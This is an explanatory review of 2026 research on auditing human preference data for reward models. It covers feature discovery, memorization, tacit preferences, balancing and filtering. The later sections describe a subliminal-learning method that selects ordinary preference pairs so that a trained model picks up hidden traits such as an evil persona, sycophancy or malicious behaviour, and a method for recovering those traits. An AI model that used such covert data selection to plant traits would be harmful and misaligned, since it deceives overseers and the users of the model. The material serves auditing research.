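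### From answer pairs to a list of features

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) describe a method that needs no hypothesis about what people prefer. They first removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, because correctness might dominate people's judgments on those questions and their method was unlikely to detect it.

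The first step uses an embedding model to turn each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers reflecting its meaning. The researchers subtract one answer's list from the other's and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences, without using the verdicts. The autoencoder has 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A feature's value is positive when the first answer has more of it and negative when the second does.

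Next, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes what separates the answers. It does this five times with different examples. A smaller model then marks which answer better fits each description in 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the description whose marks best match the feature's values, and drop the feature if that match is not statistically significant. On average, about 20 of the 32 features survived in each dataset. The average correlation between marks and values was only 0.33, so many descriptions fit their features only loosely.

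Only the last step uses the verdicts. For each feature $j$, a logistic regression predicts whether the first answer won:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell).$$

Here $z_j$ is the feature's value and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. From this, the researchers calculate how much the feature changes an answer's predicted win rate at equal length.

The first two steps are useful without the third, because a developer can use them to check which features differ between the two answers before paying for any verdicts. Verdicts can't reveal a preference about a feature that never differs, so a dataset without that variation acts like a matched split for the feature and leaves the learner's existing bias in place. For example, PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instructions for starting conversations, but their answers vary in different ways.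 PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differ mostly in tone and in whether they engage with the question. Those in Community Alignment came from one model that had been told to express diverse values, and they differ more in content.

### What the search found in seven datasets

The table gives some of the results, with changes in win rate in percentage points. LMArena is a later name for Chatbot Arena.

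| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Community Alignment | Gives practical steps, not mindset advice | +17 | 15% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
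| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement, not guidance | +10 | 18% |

Few people would have thought to check for sustainability. Three quarters of the Community Alignment annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the user had asked. A reward model could still learn to penalise the topic, even for users who ask about it.

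Some datasets also contradict each other. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. Developers often mix datasets, and a feature with opposite effects in two of them can look balanced in the mixture. A reward model that can detect which dataset a pair resembles could still use the feature in both.

The lists are far from complete for some datasets. The researchers compared them with a fine-tuned reward model using AUC, the chance that a predictor scores a random pair the first answer won higher than a random pair it lost, which is 0.5 for guessing. The sparse features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. The features recovered 93% of the reward model's advantage over guessing on LMArena but only 30% on HH-RLHF. Balancing HH-RLHF for every feature on its list would therefore leave most of the predictable signal in place, and the method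 can't be used to determine how much of that signal reflects quality.

The autoencoder probably misses features that depend on the prompt, because its input contains only the answers. It could detect a general habit of agreeing, but not whether the user was right.

An older method, Inverse Constitutional AI, asks a language model to read individual pairs and propose principles behind the verdicts. Of its top 50 principles across five datasets, 28 predicted verdicts significantly, compared with 43 for the sparse features. It also missed the dislike of refusals on LMArena.

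### Reversing a thousand verdicts on refusals

In the LMArena pairs where the refusal feature is strongest, one answer typically declines a harmful request and the other complies, and voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. Movva and colleagues reversed the preference label in up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the resulting data. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (random guessing would give 25%), a gain of 37 percentage points that the paper reports as 37%. Accuracy on the other questions did not change measurably.

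This is good evidence that the method located pairs that matter, since only the labels changed. It is weaker evidence that the votes against refusals caused the original low score. Each reversal removes one vote against refusing and adds one in favour, so the reward model might have learned to value refusals from the corrected pairs, whatever caused its earlier behaviour. Deleting the 1,000 pairs instead of reversing them would test the influence of the original votes. Reversing 1,000 refusal pairs found by keyword search would show whether the autoencoder was needed.

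The feature may also be broader than its description. It was active in 16% of pairs, but a language model found an explicit refusal in only 8.8% of pairs. If both percentages refer to the same set of pairs, almost half of the pairs where the feature is active contain no explicit refusal.

The experiment tested only one feature, so it does not confirm that the others on the lists drive learning. Movva and colleagues caution that their features may not cause people's choices, but add that a model can learn a feature anyway. It may also fail to learn one. In the MRI experiments, a network did not learn a perfect correlation with type of surgery. Each candidate feature therefore still needs to be tested with a balanced split and a random subset of the same size.

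### What a reward model learns only by seeing the pair

Verhoeven and colleagues began with the learner instead of the verdicts. They measured counterfactual memorization, which is how much better a reward model does on a pair when that pair is in its training data:

$$\mathrm{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(y_w \succ y_l) \mid \text{pair in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p(y_w \succ y_l) \mid \text{pair held out}\big].$$

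If reward models give the winner of a pair a 95% chance after training on that pair and 90% after training without it, memorization is 0.05, and the models can learn the patterns in that pair from other data. If the figures are 95% and 40%, memorization is 0.55, and training on the other data leads the models to favor the losing response.

To estimate both averages, the researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model on each of 25 random subsets of PRISM, then did the same with Community Alignment. Each pair was in 20 subsets and absent from the other five. They kept or removed all of a person's pairs together, so that a model trained without a pair couldn't learn that person's tastes from their other choices.

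Memorization scores can reveal a shortcut that nobody has named. A reward model that has learned to favour long answers will correctly judge most held-out pairs in which the longer answer won, but it usually has to be trained on a conflict pair, in which the shorter answer won, to judge that pair correctly. High memorization therefore tends to mark pairs that contradict the rules the model has learned. It also marks pairs with wrong verdicts, because no rule learned from other pairs would predict those verdicts.

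To find out which rules were involved, Verhoeven and colleagues had models annotate every answer for 84 features. These were 28 emotions and sentiments, 23 kinds of speech act, 16 behaviours such as complying or adding a disclaimer, nine measures of length and complexity, four of politeness, three of sycophancy and one of human-like self-description. They added the datasets' records about users and models. They then trained a small neural network to predict each pair's memorization from all these features, and used a standard attribution method to calculate how much each feature contributed to each prediction. The network explained 39% of the variation in memorization on PRISM and 33% on Community Alignment.

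The identity of the model that wrote an answer was one of the strongest predictors on PRISM. The reward models did much worse on held-out pairs in which an answer from an unpopular model had won, but only moderately worse on pairs of this kind that they had trained on. They had learned which models people usually prefer and memorised the exceptions. In Community Alignment, one model wrote all the answers, so the reward models could not use this shortcut.

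Length followed the same pattern. Reward models predicted unseen pairs well when the longer or more complex answer had won, but had to memorise pairs in which it had lost. The researchers also trained a version of Movva and colleagues' autoencoder on the pairs. On PRISM, the features associated with the highest memorisation described brief winning answers, some only a word long. The reward models also easily predicted wins for compliant answers but had to memorise wins for refusals.

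In the Community Alignment dataset, memorization was high for people with at most a secondary education, almost all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. The researchers found no difference in these users' English or topics, and concluded that the reward models had memorized a trait of the users. But a user's recruitment wave is the same for both answers in a pair, so it can't by itself predict which answer they preferred. The models may have learned separate preferences for these users' prompts. Or these users may have judged less consistently, which would also lower accuracy on held-out pairs and leave more to memorize. Asking the same people to judge some pairs twice would help distinguish these explanations.

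The best predictor of training performance was how strongly people preferred the winner. Pairs with a wide margin scored very high when the model trained on them but not when they were held out. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this memorization wasted, because difficult pairs need it more. But on PRISM the training objective used the margin, so part of that result comes from the training method.

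### Many random subsets and one designed split

Random subsets nearly always have about the same correlations as the full dataset. Suppose the longer answer won 60% of PRISM's 57,900 pairs. In a random 80% of them, that share would typically differ from 60% by about a tenth of a percentage point, or somewhat more if all of a user's pairs are left out together. A split balanced on length would move it to 50%. The 25 reward models therefore can't show what a learner would do if length stopped predicting the winner, so Verhoeven and colleagues describe their results as associations.

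With random subsets, the same 25 training runs cover all 84 features, whereas a designed split and its control take two runs to test one. The 25 runs also show how much reward models differ by chance, which a single control can't. It makes sense to use random subsets to choose which features to test with designed splits.

### Preferences that nobody can put into words

All these lists contain only features that a language model can describe. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked how much of human preference such descriptions can cover. They collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields, including mathematics, journalism and humour, and labelled them with real outcomes, such as whether a journal or conference accepted a paper or how many votes a story received. Most of these labels apply to single texts instead of preference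 pairs, but a feature list has the same limits in both cases.

For each of 42 tasks, the researchers compared three predictors. The first used only checks that a program can run, such as whether a code change makes a failing test pass. The second added written criteria that a language model can apply, such as whether every step of a proof follows. The third was an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the texts themselves. The researchers call the third predictor's advantage over the second the articulability gap, and use it to estimate tacit preferences, which people share but struggle to state.

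A full model that exploits shortcuts would inflate the gap, so the researchers tested candidate features in three ways. A channel test checks whether a feature carries information from outside the text, such as the time of day it was posted. One version measures whether the model can still predict the outcome after the words are scrambled. A path test checks whether a feature predicts the outcome only through another variable. For instance, horror prompts might attract both first-person stories and more votes, so first-person narration would predict votes without making a story better. In that case, first-person narration should stop predicting votes among stories of the same genre. In the third test, a language model judges whether the feature reflects how an item was collected, selected or presented rather than its quality.

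To check their tests, the researchers added a footnote mark to 55% of successful jokes and 15% of unsuccessful ones, and the tests detected it every time. This was an easy case, because a rule based on the mark alone would correctly classify 70% of jokes in a set with equal numbers of each kind. The weak stylistic differences between two language models would be harder to detect.

They corrected for spurious features in three ways, each with a counterpart in preference learning:

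| Correction | When they used it | Closest counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Fit models separately within each level of the feature | The feature occurs in over 60% of the data | A matched split |
| Delete the feature from the text | A simple search can find it, as with links and signatures | A rewritten answer |
| Subtract the part of the score that the feature predicts | All other cases | Subtracting a probe's reading |

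The third correction changes the trained model's scores without changing the model itself. Like balancing for length, it can penalise long stories if better stories tend to be longer. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that controlling for a feature changes what the model measures.

They also estimated how much they would gain by searching for more criteria. If the latest round of searching raised AUC by $G$, and a share $\mu$ of its proposals were new, the estimated value of everything still unfound is at most

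$$G\,\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}.$$

A round that added 0.004, and in which one proposal in five was new, would leave at most 0.004 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.001 for later rounds to add. This estimate assumes that searches find the most valuable criteria first. It held when the researchers stopped seven earlier searches at 30 different points and compared it with what later rounds added. But it can't account for a feature that none of the search methods would propose.

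In coding, mathematics, journalism and law, programs and written criteria together recovered at least 85% of the full model's advantage over guessing. In humour, creative writing and peer review, they generally recovered between 61% and 85%, though less on some tasks. For votes on short stories, adding criteria raised AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, close to the projected limit of 0.668. The full model initially scored 0.79, but controlling for more spurious features lowered its score towards 0.73. If the criteria's score stayed the same, this would reduce the gap between the two from about 0.125 to 0.065.

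The remaining gap could be taste, or it could be shortcuts that passed all three tests. Spangher and colleagues claim to have shown only that several other explanations fail, not that the gap is tacit knowledge. Two people who read texts with large gaps most often mentioned clear writing, a twist or a new idea, which sound more like core features than shortcuts. An experimenter can't build a balanced split for something nobody can measure, and might not want to if the gap reflects core features.

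### Ten features and 60,000 pairs

A search can return more features than a dataset can balance. Suppose an experimenter records whether the winning answer has more or less of each of ten features. That gives $2^{10}$ = 1,024 possible combinations, or cells. A dataset of 60,000 pairs, slightly larger than PRISM, averages about 59 pairs per cell. If the two answers can also have equal amounts of a feature, there are $3^{10}$ = 59,049 cells, or about one pair per cell. With 84 features, there are about 2 × 10²⁵ cells even without ties.

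The pairs will also be spread unevenly across the combinations. If each feature independently favours the winner 60% of the time, all ten favour the winner in about 363 of the 60,000 pairs and the loser in about six. To make every combination uninformative, the experimenter has to match each one with its opposite, in which every "more" becomes "less", and discard pairs from the larger group until the two are equal. This leaves about 32,000 pairs.

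Reweighting makes better use of the data. In this example, the experimenter multiplies a pair's weight by 0.5/0.6 for each feature that favours the winner and by 0.5/0.4 for each that favours the loser. The table compares the two methods, using the usual formula for effective sample size.

| Features balanced | Pairs left after discarding | Effective size after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48,000 | 57,600 |
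| 5 | 38,100 | 48,900 |
| 10 | 32,000 | 39,900 |
| 84 | almost none | 1,900 |

Reweighting needs one number per feature instead of a count for every cell, but it doesn't remove the problem. With ten features, the heaviest pair counts 58 times as much as the lightest, so a few wrong verdicts can have a large effect. Real features are also correlated, which makes the weights harder to calculate, and large networks don't always respond to the weights. Balancing features that accompany quality can still produce penalties on those features.

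Logistic regression takes even less work. A single regression can use every pair to predict the verdict from all ten differences at once. Each coefficient shows what a feature adds to the prediction when the other nine stay the same. With values of +1 and −1, the standard error of each coefficient would be about 0.008 if the features were uncorrelated, which is small enough to detect very slight preferences.

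But this regression describes the verdicts, not what a model learned from them. To estimate how much a trained reward model relies on each feature, the experimenter can use the same differences to predict the model's score gaps. These estimates can be wrong if the list of features is incomplete. For example, if the list leaves out thoroughness, a model that rewards thorough answers will appear to reward length.

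A designed experiment can also test several features at once. A standard plan in industrial statistics covers up to 11 factors in 12 runs. For ten features, each of the 12 training sets would be balanced for some features and not for others. Each feature would be balanced in six sets, and for any two features, the four combinations of balanced and not balanced would occur equally often. Comparing the six reward models trained on sets balanced for a feature with the other six then estimates the effect of balancing it. Testing the ten features separately, each with its own control, would take 20 runs. The plan assumes that the effects roughly add up, and all 12 sets should be the same size.

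### Weighting pairs by their predicted effect

Another approach estimates how each pair affects the learner, without identifying features. *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026) describes a method that calculates the gradient of the DPO loss for each pair, scores it against a reference gradient and drops pairs with negative scores. Its experiments include training sets with 20% or 40% corrupted labels and compare the method with removing pairs at random.

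Such a filter could strengthen a shortcut. If the reference gradient comes from data in which longer answers usually win, it will favour length. Conflict pairs have gradients that oppose this, so some will get negative scores, and removing them would leave a set that favours the shortcut more strongly. The filter may be unable to distinguish valuable exceptions from wrong labels. A reference set balanced for known shortcuts would reduce the risk.

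The predictions are not always reliable. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which estimates of an example's influence corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed or reweighted it.

Results from filtering are also mixed. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, the interpretability company Goodfire studied a version of OLMo 2 that began to comply with some harmful requests after DPO. The researchers used probes to find the responsible preference pairs, and removing them before retraining significantly reduced the behaviour. The same method failed when Blank and colleagues applied it to sycophancy in OLMo 3. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* tested probes, a language-model judge and activation-based methods on broad behaviours learned in supervised tuning. Removing the highest-scoring examples often reduced these behaviours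 less than removing random ones.

Filtering may work when the behaviour comes from a limited set of pairs, as it seems to with the votes against refusals on LMArena, but not when the signal is spread weakly across many pairs, as it seems to be in OLMo 3.

### Traits that no single pair shows

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, created such thinly spread signals on purpose. They choose a trait and write it as an instruction $s$, such as one to always answer in Spanish. They then score every pair in an ordinary preference dataset by how much the instruction increases a model's preference for the winner:

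$$\Delta = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x, s)}{\pi(y_l \mid x, s)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)}.$$

The researchers keep the highest-scoring pairs and train another model on them without the instruction. The model trained on the Spanish subset answered in Spanish, although the pairs contained no Spanish. The method also made models prefer a particular animal or take on the persona of an evil ruler. The same subset affected models from different families.

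This happens because many small pushes add up. Suppose each selected pair moves the model towards the trait by 0.02 units on average, with random variation of 1 unit. A single pair would then push towards the trait only 51% of the time. Over 25,000 pairs, the pushes add up to 500 units, while the random variation adds up to only about 158. In lecture notes on this work, Syla and Li (2026) conclude that an audit has to examine the combined effect of the data, because individual pairs can look harmless.

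This is a serious problem for an audit that uses a language model to read examples. It also limits feature lists, since an autoencoder with 32 features is unlikely to have one for a faint difference. Balancing a selected subset for length, formatting and tone might leave most of the trait's signal intact.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, search for the combined effect by leaving the model's weights fixed and looking for an instruction that would make it fit the training data better. They first optimise a "soft prompt", a list of numbers that takes the place of an instruction's words. Then they ask the model to put this prompt into words, and they build up the text sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best fit the data.

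They tested this on number sequences written by a model instructed to love a certain animal. The recovered text included the animal's name in 18 of 20 runs. Seven other methods, which did not involve having the model describe a soft prompt, never produced the name. The search also recovered the animal from data that had barely changed the models trained on it, so finding a signal in data does not prove that a learner absorbs it.

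From 740,000 preference pairs, Hu and colleagues used Aden-Ali and colleagues' score to select 25,000 that should encourage sycophancy and another 25,000 that should encourage malicious behaviour. Training on either subset increased the intended trait compared with training on random pairs. They then ran the search three times for each of five models, using one language model to guess from the recovered text how behaviour might have changed and another to check the guesses. For almost every model, at least one of the three texts led to correct guesses of the trait in most attempts. Texts recovered from random pairs almost never did.

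An auditor who didn't know the trait would have more difficulty, because the three texts can differ and some contain invented details. One text that revealed sycophancy also described the model as judgemental about carbohydrates. A single instruction is likely to capture only the strongest effect, and these subsets had strong effects by design. Blank and colleagues found that the same selection method raised sycophancy on the older dataset used here but did not meaningfully raise it on OLMo 3's single-pair data.

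The recovered text could still supply the candidate feature that a split experiment needs, though Hu and colleagues did not try this. An experimenter could use the text as the instruction $s$, calculate $\Delta$ for every pair, and select a training set in which positive and negative values cancel. If a learner trained on that set showed less of the trait than one trained on a random subset of the same size, the signal would have contributed to the behaviour, even if no reader could find it in any pair.
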